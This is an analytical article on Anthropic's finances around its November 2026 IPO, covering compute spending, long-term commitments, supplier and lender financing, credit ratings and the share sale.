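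The lower total, $8.9 billion, is almost certainly right. It matches the quarterly figures, and Kahn's own statement that Anthropic earned more than two dollars for every dollar of compute fits the second quarter only if compute cost about $5.6 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including researchers' pay. If serving customers took $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion, research compute took about $6.5 billion, and the other $3.2 billion of the research expense must have gone to other things. Personnel costs for the half were $3.15 billion, which could explain most of that difference, although not all of those employees were researchers.

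On this reading, for each dollar customers paid in the first half, Anthropic spent about 15 cents running Claude for them and up to 40 cents on research compute. The research figure is a maximum because it may include capacity for free users and Anthropic's own staff.

The split explains why estimates of Anthropic's profit margin differ so widely. In June, Rolfes subtracted all compute from revenue and expected a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. After the filing, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* used 85 percent, the result of subtracting only the $2.4 billion from $16.3 billion of revenue. Gross margin leaves out the cost of developing future models because accountants count it as research.

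Anthropic's cost of serving customers had fallen quickly as a share of revenue. According to Kahn, the cost rose by 135 percent from the first half of 2025, while revenue rose by about 1,300 percent. Serving customers therefore took about 88 cents of each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 15 cents a year later.

Most of the compute money goes to research, which Anthropic can't treat as optional because customers spend most of their money on models less than six months old. In the short run, though, a developer can respond to a jump in demand by moving chips from research to serving customers, since many of the same chips can do both. That may be how Anthropic more than doubled its revenue in the first quarter with so little new compute. When demand falls, moving the chips back to research saves no money, because Anthropic still has to pay for them.

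### A year of revenue against a year of bills

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $16.956 billion, it would total $67.8 billion over the next four quarters, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the same period. The total would be about $87 billion if revenue grew by 10 percent a quarter, and about $109 billion if it grew by 20 percent a quarter.

These sums leave out staff and Anthropic's other costs. Its adjusted third-quarter profit implies that costs other than compute, share-based pay and donations were about $4.6 billion, or $18 billion a year. The last column of the table also subtracts these costs, on the generous assumption that they don't grow.

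| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | After $70.7 billion of commitments | After $18 billion of other costs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $67.8 billion | −$3 billion | −$21 billion |
| 10% | About $87 billion | +$16 billion | −$2 billion |
| 20% | About $109 billion | +$39 billion | +$20 billion |

Anthropic thus breaks even if its revenue grows by about 11 percent a quarter. Revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, its slowest rate in a year. Another four quarters at that rate would bring in about $195 billion, more than twice what the company needs to cover these costs. The growth rate could fall by 75 percent and revenue would still cover the first-year bills.

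The table probably understates the cost of growth, because Anthropic would need more compute than it has already ordered if its sales doubled. Keeping SpaceX's chips for the whole year could add as much as $17 billion in costs, which would use up most of the surplus in the 20 percent case. Anthropic's revenue would need to grow about 25 percent a quarter to keep its total committed spending at 58 percent of revenue, the third-quarter share.

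The later years are harder to pay for. Commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If compute again took 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, which agrees with Williams's statement that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. To reach $200 billion a year by the spring of 2029, the middle of that period, revenue would have to grow about 10 percent a quarter, or almost 50 percent a year, for almost three years. That is slow by the standards of 2026 but very fast for a company with $68 billion of annual sales.

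Anthropic may also have to pay more than the stated total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total. This range is probably a raised estimate for the Google-designed chips due from 2028.

Nolan reported that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit on September 30. In the no-growth case, with other costs unchanged, Anthropic would use about $21 billion of that in the first year and about $68 billion a year after that, and the money would run out sometime in 2029. The roughly $117 billion that Anthropic itself received from the November share sales would carry it just past the end of 2030, when the heaviest bills end. The estimate is rough, since Anthropic would have to repay the credit and a company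 with no growth would try to get out of leases. But it suggests that Anthropic already had enough money to survive a short period of disappointing revenue, and that the IPO money would let it last through a much longer one.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's revenue is less certain than its bills. Most of it comes from business customers who pay by use, and according to Kahn, many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic mostly finds out what customers will pay when they use Claude, whereas a software company that sells annual subscriptions usually knows most of the coming year's revenue in January.

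In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), this measure combines payments for services not yet delivered with the unearned part of contracts that customers cannot cancel. It is the closest thing Anthropic discloses to guaranteed future revenue, and it was less than the company's revenue in the second quarter alone. On the same date, Anthropic's fixed and minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, were about $265.6 billion, nearly 25 times as much.

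Anthropic will have to pay nearly all of its purchase commitments, whereas the $10.8 billion understates its future revenue because it leaves out what usage-based customers will spend without having committed to it. Electricity companies also have few customers who commit to using a set amount of power, but their revenue is steady because people need electricity and have little choice of supplier. Businesses that use Claude can switch to a model from OpenAI or Google, or to a cheaper open model, and many already use more than one.

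Because Anthropic earns a high margin on serving customers, most of any lost revenue would come out of profit. If customers cut their use by 10 percent from the third-quarter level, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue a quarter. At first-half costs, it would save at most about $250 million in serving costs, and almost nothing if it had already committed to paying for the chips. Its adjusted profit for the third quarter was $2.5 billion, so a drop in use of about 15 percent would eliminate it.

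Forrester wrote that some organizations had already reduced their use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by June because of its cost. Usage-based prices make this easy, since a finance department can save money by limiting each engineer's spending.

Anthropic has tried to narrow the mismatch by offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending. These contracts resemble Anthropic's own with its cloud suppliers and pass some of the risk to customers. But Nolan reported that these discounts, together with price cuts on new models, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47. The figure doesn't separate discounts given in return for commitments from cuts made in response to competitors' lower prices.

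### Buying compute for growth that comes late

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei said Anthropic bought less compute than its own forecasts might justify because overestimating revenue could bankrupt it. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, he said, and a company that trusted the trend could order enough compute to support $1 trillion of annual revenue at the end of 2027. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He thought a developer could be ruined if it was wrong about the growth rate, or if it was right about the rate but expected the growth a year too early.

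The same delay does more damage to a company that has planned for faster growth. Suppose Anthropic orders compute for revenue growth of 10 percent a quarter from the third quarter of 2026, but revenue stays flat for a year before the growth begins. Over two years, it would take in about $59 billion less than planned. If it had ordered for growth of 20 percent a quarter, the same delay would leave revenue about $159 billion below plan, which is more than the cash and credit it had in September.

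Amodei also told Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it, because it orders its data centers in advance. The second quarter fits this rule well, but in the third Anthropic lost money even though it had underestimated demand. The rule assumes that a company short of compute will move chips from research to customers rather than buy more. Anthropic bought more at short notice, probably because it did not want to turn customers away or fall behind in research.

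Caution therefore has a downside too, and the third quarter helps explain why Anthropic became less cautious. It signed most of its commitments after Amodei's interview. Because it orders capacity a year or more ahead, much of what it committed to buy was for demand nobody could yet observe, which is the situation he had warned about.

The main reply is that these orders are modest compared with Anthropic's revenue growth. Its third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier. Over the same year, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million.

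Existing customers also tend to spend more over time. Rijo reported net revenue retention of approximately 900 percent in September, meaning that the customers from a year earlier were together paying about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who had left. In June, Rolfes had estimated only 140 percent, with 170 as an upper limit. If the 900 percent covers all customers and compares the same quarters, customers from the third quarter of 2025 provided more than $12 billion of the $17 billion in revenue a year later.

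Among Anthropic's business customers, the top 5 percent of Claude Code users spend about 20 times as much per month as people who do not use the tool. Hobart's explanation for why heavy users keep spending more is that some of the software they write calls Claude each time somebody uses it. A travel planner built with Claude, for example, can bring Anthropic revenue for years. This income could be steadier than the contracts suggest, because rewriting a working product to use another company's model takes effort.

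Retention of 900 percent was nonetheless measured during a boom, so it is weak evidence of how customers would behave in a slump. Customers can't multiply their spending on Claude by nine every year, and those who have raised it that quickly have a lot of room to cut it. Anthropic told investors in the October prospectus that it expected its growth rate to decline. The slowdown in the third quarter may have been temporary. Mowshowitz blamed it partly on some unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI, and thought growth was likely to pick up again in the fourth quarter. His explanation is reassuring about demand for AI in general, but it also means that a weak generation of models can slow Anthropic's revenue growth within a few months, while the bills for its compute last for years.

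Better software and newer chips let Anthropic answer more questions with the same power and equipment, which is one reason the cost of serving customers fell so far relative to revenue. Anthropic also expects to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct as its sites open. If short-term compute carried a 25 percent premium in the third quarter, removing that premium would have cut compute spending from 58 percent of revenue to about 52 percent.

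But efficiency helps less when compute costs are fixed. A company that learns to serve its customers with half its chips still has to pay for the other half, so it gains only if it can sell the spare capacity or use it for profitable research. Competitors also become more efficient and cut their prices, so part of the savings goes to customers. Efficiency therefore makes growth more profitable for Anthropic, but it would help little if growth stopped.

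### Fixed payments and the freedom to slow down

Critics worry that a company with such large bills cannot afford to slow down when its models become dangerous. Anthropic's prospectus, as Kahn quoted it, supports part of their case: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the commitments. Because new models bring in most of the revenue, delaying one for several months for safety could cost billions of dollars while the payments for chips continued. Mowshowitz thought that the prospectus downplayed Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Dario Amodei called in September for slower improvement of AI models, but as Mowshowitz read the filing, Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company and will not slow down alone, since that would do no good unless the whole industry took part. Anthropic's directors have more legal freedom than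 most to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, because a public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its mission, in this case developing AI responsibly, and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its landlords and cloud suppliers have not agreed to accept less money for that purpose. An industry-wide slowdown would not reduce what Anthropic owes them either, but it would stop rivals from winning its customers with better models, and Anthropic could use the chips it had reserved for training to sell more of its existing models. If it slowed down alone, it would have to rely on its cash reserve, which the money from the IPO makes last longer.

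## How much private investors, suppliers and lenders could supply

Less than six months before its IPO, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in its Series H round. OpenAI had raised $122 billion privately in March. Anthropic's suppliers had also promised it up to $77 billion more, and banks and investment firms were lending tens of billions of dollars against chips that Anthropic would use. If Anthropic listed because private money was running out, at least one of these sources should show signs of strain.

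### The limits of private rounds

The size of the IPO doesn't by itself show that Anthropic needed the stock market. OpenAI's round was worth about 14 percent of the company's $852 billion valuation, as reported by youraireference.pages.dev (2026), a small AI news site. At its Series H valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic could have raised the November total of $119.5 billion by selling about 11 percent of the company. This comparison assumes that Anthropic could have found as many willing buyers as OpenAI did. It also doesn't account for how much of OpenAI's money came from companies that wanted OpenAI as a customer.

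Series H had more lead investors than either of the two rounds before it. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, lists one lead investor for the $13 billion Series F in September 2025 and two for Series G. For Series H, Anthropic named four leads and six co-leads. Each of the four leads invested more than $2 billion, according to youraireference.pages.dev, which cited Bloomberg.

Anthropic also said that $15 billion of the round came from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which had already committed the money. The remaining $50 billion came from other investors. Anthropic named 30, including the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, so they invested an average of about $1.7 billion each, or less if it did not name them all. At that average, a private round of $119.5 billion would have needed about 70 investors, and many of the obvious candidates had just invested.

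The cloud companies probably supplied more than the Series H announcement suggests. Google and Amazon also bought about $15 billion of a separate class of preferred shares that spring. Adding this to the $95 billion from the two main rounds gives $110 billion, almost exactly the total Anthropic raised in the first half of the year, so this $15 billion is probably separate from the $15 billion in the Series H announcement. Amazon's figures support this. In April it promised $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, but by October only $15 billion of the later money remained, and the $5 billion difference matches its contribution to Series H. If so, companies that sell compute to Anthropic supplied at least $30 billion, or 27 percent, of the money it raised in those six months.

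Other investors therefore supplied up to $80 billion in half a year, which suggests that private funding was not running out. But they were investing while Anthropic's valuation was rising more than fivefold in just under nine months, between Series F and Series H. Each round was also more than twice as large as the one before. If the next private round had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about $140 billion.

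Some investors may also have put money into Series H only because they expected an IPO. Reporters had written about the plan since March, and Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus four days after announcing the round. An investor putting in $2 billion would probably have been more cautious if Anthropic had intended to stay private for years. Series H is therefore good evidence that Anthropic could raise a large sum privately in May, but weaker evidence that it could have kept doing so every few months without an IPO planned.

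### How suppliers finance their own customer

In a typical supplier-financing deal, Anthropic signs a contract to buy compute over several years, and the seller agrees to invest in Anthropic or lend to it. The seller usually provides some of the money upfront and the rest when Anthropic meets certain conditions. In return, the seller gets shares or a note that may later convert into shares. Anthropic pays the seller as it uses the compute.

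According to Zinner's account of the October prospectus, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under an agreement signed in March and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. To get this money, Anthropic has to meet conditions in certain compute contracts with other companies and reach targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic said it had beaten such targets in the past. It had drawn none of the $20 billion by June 30, and the amount available falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares at the IPO.

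Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares under an agreement signed in April. Its remaining $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps, each tied to a compute capacity milestone. Amazon's investment therefore depends on the growth of its own sales to Anthropic, while Google's depends partly on how much Anthropic's customers spend.

Broadcom's $42 billion consists of notes that only take the place of rent, so Anthropic receives no cash. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report from October 1, said that the notes could convert into Anthropic shares and that Broadcom could bring in another lender to finance them. Anthropic did not expect to issue any before the IPO. But in April it had already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it might have to add more.

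Outsiders can't judge how easily Anthropic could draw on this funding because, according to Rijo, the published contracts redact Google's revenue targets and the capacity amounts behind Amazon's milestones. Even if Anthropic met every condition, the $77 billion would cover little more than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, and less than a tenth of the $900.9 billion total.

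These arrangements help a fast-growing company pay for more growth, but their conditions also make the money least dependable in a slump, when Anthropic would need it most. If revenue fell short, Google could defer part of its funding. KSL reported that certain defaults could make much of Anthropic's lease debt due immediately while also limiting its use of the Broadcom notes to pay that debt.

### What the ownership caps allow

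Anthropic's agreements limit Google to 14.99 percent of the company and Amazon to 12 percent. Both were close to their limits by mid-2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that court documents put Google's stake at roughly 14 percent. It also cited estimates that put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens. The 12 percent cap suggests those estimates were too high or included notes that had not yet converted to shares.

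A supplier that has reached its ownership cap can still buy enough new shares to keep its percentage the same. Suppose Amazon owns 12 of a company's 100 shares and the company issues 100 more. Amazon can buy 12 of the new shares and still own 12 percent, but other investors have to buy the remaining 88. If Google and Amazon are both at their caps, they can together buy about 27 percent of any new issue. In a sale of $119.5 billion, that would be about $32 billion, and Anthropic would have to find other buyers for more than $87 billion.

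Any future financing from suppliers above either cap would be a loan, in the form of interest-free notes. Amazon already holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free notes, which did not convert into shares because conversion would have taken its stake above 12 percent. Anthropic has to repay them, although Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

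Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps seem to exist more for the suppliers' benefit than for Anthropic's. Anthropic limits its suppliers' influence through its Class N shares, which, according to its prospectus, generally carry no votes and are held mainly by business partners. Anthropic could therefore have taken more money from suppliers without the founders losing much control, but unless the suppliers waived their caps, only a limited amount of it could be equity.

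### A dollar from Google and back

Suppose Google pays Anthropic $1 for new shares, and Anthropic spends that dollar on Google's cloud. If the electricity, chips and staff needed to provide the service cost Google 60 cents, an illustrative figure, the accounts look like this.

| Step | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google buys shares | Pays $1 and receives shares worth $1 | Receives $1 and issues shares |
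| Anthropic buys compute | Receives $1 of revenue and spends 60 cents providing the service | Pays $1 and uses the compute |
| Result | Has spent 60 cents and owns shares worth $1 | Has used $1 of compute, and its other shareholders own a little less of the company |

Google has in effect exchanged computing for shares. If Anthropic fails, Google loses the 60 cents it spent to provide each dollar's worth of computing, while an outside investor in the same shares would lose the whole dollar. This helps explain why a supplier may keep investing at a price that other investors find too high. This advantage matters less when Google has no spare capacity, because it could have sold the same computing to another customer for a dollar.

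Broadcom supplies the equipment in exchange for a promise of shares or of later payment with interest, so it doesn't have to advance Anthropic any cash.

### The charge that circular deals inflate demand

Critics worry that suppliers can manufacture demand for their own products this way. A chipmaker lends to an AI company, which orders chips, and the chipmaker reports a growing order book. Other companies take the orders as proof of demand and build more data centers. If people don't buy enough AI services to pay for those data centers, orders can fall, along with the value of the loans and the AI company's shares.

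The suppliers' accounts can make the effect look larger. Rijo (2026) reported in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter. Amazon told Fortune that the gain came from Series G and from converting some of its notes into shares. Amazon can thus report revenue from selling compute to Anthropic and also a profit when other investors raise Anthropic's valuation, which they do partly because Anthropic has secured so much compute.

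PitchBook (2026) warned that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders as well as its largest business counterparties, so a pullback by either after the IPO would hurt both Anthropic's revenue and its funding. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that a lot of financing now depended on the revenue of just two companies. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thought Broadcom was lending because its rival Nvidia had already used its own balance sheet the same way. If he is right, a supplier's willingness to finance Anthropic partly reflects competition between chipmakers, which makes it weaker evidence that Anthropic is a safe borrower.

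The suppliers' money covers only a small part of what Anthropic has promised to pay them. In the October prospectus, Google's purchase and remaining offer totaled $30 billion, and Amazon's totaled $20 billion. Sean put Anthropic's minimum payments to the two companies at $231.3 billion. Their $50 billion would cover about 22 percent of that, and adding the cloud companies' $15 billion from Series H raises the share to 28 percent at most. The rest has to come from customers, other investors or lenders.

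In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion exceeded its compute spending of about $18.8 billion. In the third quarter it also bought expensive capacity at short notice because demand had exceeded its plans, which suggests that the demand was real and not a product of accounting. However, Forlini noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Anthropic's models, so part of its revenue comes from companies that also supply and finance it.

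The criticism is therefore weak for 2026 but more serious for later years, because most of the orders are for capacity that Anthropic has not yet received and may not yet have customers for. Selling shares to the public reduces the problem somewhat. Most buyers of listed shares don't sell chips or cloud capacity, and Anthropic keeps their money if a supplier decides to invest less.

### Bank credit and loans against leased chips

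Anthropic also turned to banks. It already had a revolving credit line of about $2.5 billion, which it could repay and draw on again. In August, Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that a larger line was attracting more than its target of about $10 billion. Anthropic completed a five-year line of $15 billion in September, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”* (2026), a Chinese report on the prospectus.

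Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, named 17 banks in the lending group. Morgan Stanley led it, and Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had prominent roles. All four were also lead banks on the IPO and could expect large fees from it, so their willingness to lend may be weaker evidence of Anthropic's creditworthiness than it seems. The credit line would cover only about two and a half months of the first year's commitments.

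The much larger loans went to companies set up to buy chips for Anthropic. In May, Apollo and Blackstone, two investment firms that manage money for insurers and pension funds, were offering investors a deal of about $36 billion. They completed it in early June at $35 billion, as Quartz (2026) reported and Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) confirmed. The law firm added that the lenders would pay out the money over several years, so the full $35 billion did not change hands in June.

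The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own the chips and owe the debt. It borrows money to buy Google-designed chips, leases them to Anthropic, and repays its lenders from the rent. 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易* gives the details of the funding.

| Part of the financing | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes, sold to banks | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
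| A2 notes, sold to insurers and others | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity from Apollo's Atlas SP unit | $0.8 billion | None | No |

If Anthropic stops paying rent, the vehicle has to sell the chips. Suppose it still owes $30 billion on the two guaranteed parts and the used chips sell for $12 billion. Broadcom would have to pay the other $18 billion, and the holders of the B notes would probably get nothing. Most of the lenders were therefore relying on Broadcom's credit rather than Anthropic's. Only $4.5 billion of the debt depended on Anthropic and the value of used chips, and those lenders wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest than the holders of the A2 notes. At that higher rate, the A2 notes would have cost another $660 million a year in interest.

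In August, Dina's *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of talks on a second deal, which might raise as much as $100 billion, including about $30 billion of riskier junior debt. By mid-October the plan was for $42 billion of senior and $18 billion of junior debt, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). On October 26, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Broadcom announced a $63 billion transaction for chips that Anthropic would start receiving in 2027 (*Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*, 2026). Broadcom again supported the senior part.

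The announcement described the financing as committed, meaning that the lenders had promised the money but not necessarily paid it out. The $100 billion discussed in August is hard to compare with the $63 billion agreed in October, because the August talks also covered chips for other companies, while the October deal covered only Anthropic. The lower total, and the especially large drop in the junior part, may therefore not mean that lenders had reached a limit.

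Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth". He had chips to sell, but the evidence supports him up to a point. Lenders agreed to provide about $98 billion for Anthropic's chips in less than five months, while the company was still private. (Anthropic's lease commitments already include the rent that will repay this debt, so adding the loans to the commitments would count the same chips twice.)

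Park (2026) described a data center that a group of banks would finance, with support from Google, and that Anthropic would lease. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand that summer, so its decision to lease shows that it preferred to keep its cash, not that it was unable to pay. The article's title, *Anthropic Can’t Self-Fund Infrastructure Despite a $965 Billion Valuation*, makes the opposite case.

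A better reason to expect a limit is that a company with a stronger credit record has to guarantee most of the debt. Broadcom backed $30 billion in the first deal and probably more than $40 billion in the second. It could probably back more, since it forecast about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year, but each guarantee makes it more dependent on one customer. Anthropic would eventually have to borrow more on its own credit.

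### How lenders judged Anthropic's credit

In June the credit-rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (2026), which cited documents obtained by the Financial Times. That is one step below investment grade, which starts at BBB−, and many insurers and pension funds buy little or no debt rated below that line. Anthropic gave KBRA figures for revenue and adjusted operating income but not for free cash flow, so KBRA's analysts made their own estimates and used a simpler risk score instead of a full financial model.

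Anthropic and its banks wanted a better grade from the three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that bankers were pressing for investment-grade ratings quickly. Such ratings would improve the terms of Anthropic's $15 billion credit line. According to CFi.CN, the banks would release the collateral they hold if two major agencies rated Anthropic investment grade, and the interest rate would fall from 1.25 percentage points above the benchmark at BBB− to 0.75 points at A.

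SpaceX showed that a listing could open the bond market to a company losing money. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* recounted that SpaceX received investment-grade ratings from all three agencies and approached bond investors ten days after its June IPO. CFi.CN reported that SpaceX raised $25 billion but that the bonds then fell in price, which may have made buyers warier of the next AI company.

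Tony Trzcinka, who manages investment-grade bonds at Impax Asset Management, thought Anthropic's current debts were low enough for an investment-grade rating. He expected the rating agencies to focus more on its future commitments, its short history and its circular relationships with suppliers. On October 30, EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026) reported that Blackstone had told investors to expect a rating below investment grade, after earlier expecting an investment-grade one. On November 23, after the IPO, Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reported that fund managers still expected a junk rating of BB, one step lower than KBRA's.

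These were fund managers' predictions, not decisions by the rating agencies. Still, they suggest that the IPO would not quickly give Anthropic access to cheap debt. If fund managers expected a BB rating even after Anthropic had raised a record sum, they were probably more concerned about the size of its commitments and its uncertain revenue than about whether its shares were listed.

### What listed shares add

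Besides reaching more buyers, a listed company can raise money faster than a private one. A listed company worth $1 trillion can sell another 2 percent for about $20 billion, often within a few days, because its shares already have a market price. The banks that run an IPO usually make the company wait some months before selling more shares, but after that it can sell more as often as investors will buy. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could need new money sooner than planned, according to CFi.CN.

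Public investors also attach fewer conditions than Google and Amazon do. Anthropic keeps what it raised in November even if its revenue stops growing, although selling more shares would then raise less because their price would fall.

Shareholders' money also protects lenders and landlords, because a company has to pay its debts before its shareholders receive anything. If a company has $50 billion of debts and $100 billion of cash from selling shares, it can lose half the cash and still pay everyone it owes. A high share price gives less protection. GlobalCapital noted that lenders find a high valuation comforting, but "you can't use it to repay debt". If Anthropic's customers left, its share price would probably collapse at about the time its landlords began to worry. Anthropic would still have the cash it had already raised, and the roughly $117 billion it received in November would cover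 about 20 months of commitments at the first-year rate.

The second chip financing is the most direct evidence that lenders cared about the IPO. According to an October 6 headline on Wallstreetcn, the $42 billion of senior debt rested on Broadcom's credit, while the $18 billion of junior debt was waiting for Anthropic's IPO. The junior lenders had more reason to wait, because only they would depend mainly on Anthropic for repayment, and after the IPO they could see its accounts and how much cash it had raised. But Blackstone committed to part of the junior debt on October 26, more than three weeks before trading began. Landlords had also leased Anthropic hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of capacity without waiting for the IPO. The listing probably made the lenders taking the most risk more willing to commit, but most of Anthropic's creditors signed before it happened.

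## What the IPO raised, who bought and what the money is for

Anthropic sold 1.103 billion new shares to the public at $83 each, and its founders sold another 23.6 million of their own. The public offering raised $93.5 billion before fees, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion, according to its closing statement. Seven technology companies paid Anthropic another $26.0 billion for 313 million shares at the same price in a private placement, a sale to selected buyers. The two sales brought Anthropic about $117.6 billion before fees and about $117 billion after them, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

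### How a $61 billion offering grew to $93.5 billion

The offering would have raised about what bankers had predicted in March if it had priced at $74, the middle of the original $70 to $78 range. The rest of the money came from changes Anthropic and its banks made between November 18 and 20.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| 825 million shares at $74, the middle of the range | About $61 billion |
| Price increase from $74 to $83 | $7.4 billion |
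| Another 155 million shares at $83 | $12.9 billion |
| Banks' option to buy 147 million shares at $83 | $12.2 billion |
| Total | $93.5 billion |

More than three-quarters of the increase came from extra shares and the rest from the higher price. If Anthropic had needed a fixed sum, it could have sold fewer shares, since about 736 million at the higher price of $83 would have raised the original $61 billion. It sold more, which left its existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, but with $900.9 billion of commitments it could use almost any amount.

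Demand was strong despite a falling market. The Nasdaq had dropped more than 11 percent since early October, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Altimeter Capital, an early investor in Anthropic, had been cutting its holdings in companies that make chips and build data centers. It still asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, the largest request in the firm's 20-year history.

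*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that Anthropic also set aside up to 20 percent of the IPO shares for retail investors. Twenty percent of the offering was worth about $16 billion before the banks used their option. Few retail investors could have joined a private round, so this allocation supports the argument that a listing reaches new investors. Altimeter's request suggests that some of the remaining money came from firms that already owned shares and wanted more.

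Index funds will probably add to the demand. Nasdaq changed its rules in May so that some very large companies can join the Nasdaq-100 index soon after listing, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). Funds that track the index then have to buy the shares. They buy from existing shareholders, so Anthropic receives nothing from these purchases, but the added demand may help it get a better price if it sells more shares later.

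### Trading since November 19

Anthropic's shares have moved a great deal in their first two weeks.

| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| November 20, close | $88.30 or $88.91 | +6% or +7% |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| Lowest price in the week of November 23 | $73.85 | −11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |
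| Early December, latest close | $119.68 | +44% |

On the first day the price dropped from $111.50 to about $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The whole market was falling that day, and US indexes had reached seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The shares fell below the offer price before recovering on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported the latest close and a high of $123.18.

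This trading did not change what Anthropic raised, because the buyers and sellers were other investors, but the price changes show how much the date of a share sale can matter. The 1.417 billion shares Anthropic sold to the public and its suppliers would have raised about $105 billion at the lowest price in the week after the listing and about $170 billion at the latest close. The $65 billion difference is nearly as much as all the commitments due in the year to September 2027, which is a good reason to raise money early.

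If Anthropic had waited two weeks and sold the same number of shares at $119.68, it would have received $52 billion more. Its executives could not have known that in November, and such a large sale might have pushed the price down. The first trade, at $111.50, doesn't prove that they set the price too low either, since the stock closed below $83 three trading days later.

Published valuations of the company differ because they count different shares. NPR valued it at around $1.5 trillion at the offer price, and *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) put it at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Both figures imply about 18 billion shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counted 13.4 billion outstanding, worth $1.1 trillion at the $83 offer price. The higher count probably includes shares that Anthropic may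 still issue to employees and to holders of its convertible notes. By that count, Anthropic sold just under 8 percent of itself in November. This was a slightly larger share than it sold in its Series H round in May, and it raised $52 billion more than in that round.

### The seven buyers in the private placement

All seven companies in the private placement make or sell something Anthropic's compute depends on. Zinner gave amounts for three of them.

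| Buyer | Role in supplying compute | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs TPU chips and rents out cloud capacity | About $10 billion |
| AMD | Designs GPUs | $2.5 billion |
| Broadcom | Helps make Google's TPUs and leases equipment to Anthropic | About $1 billion |
| Nvidia | Designs GPUs | Part of the remaining $12.5 billion |
| Microsoft | Rents out cloud capacity | Part of the remaining $12.5 billion |
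| Micron | Makes memory chips | Part of the remaining $12.5 billion |
| TSMC Partners | Investment arm of TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design | Part of the remaining $12.5 billion |

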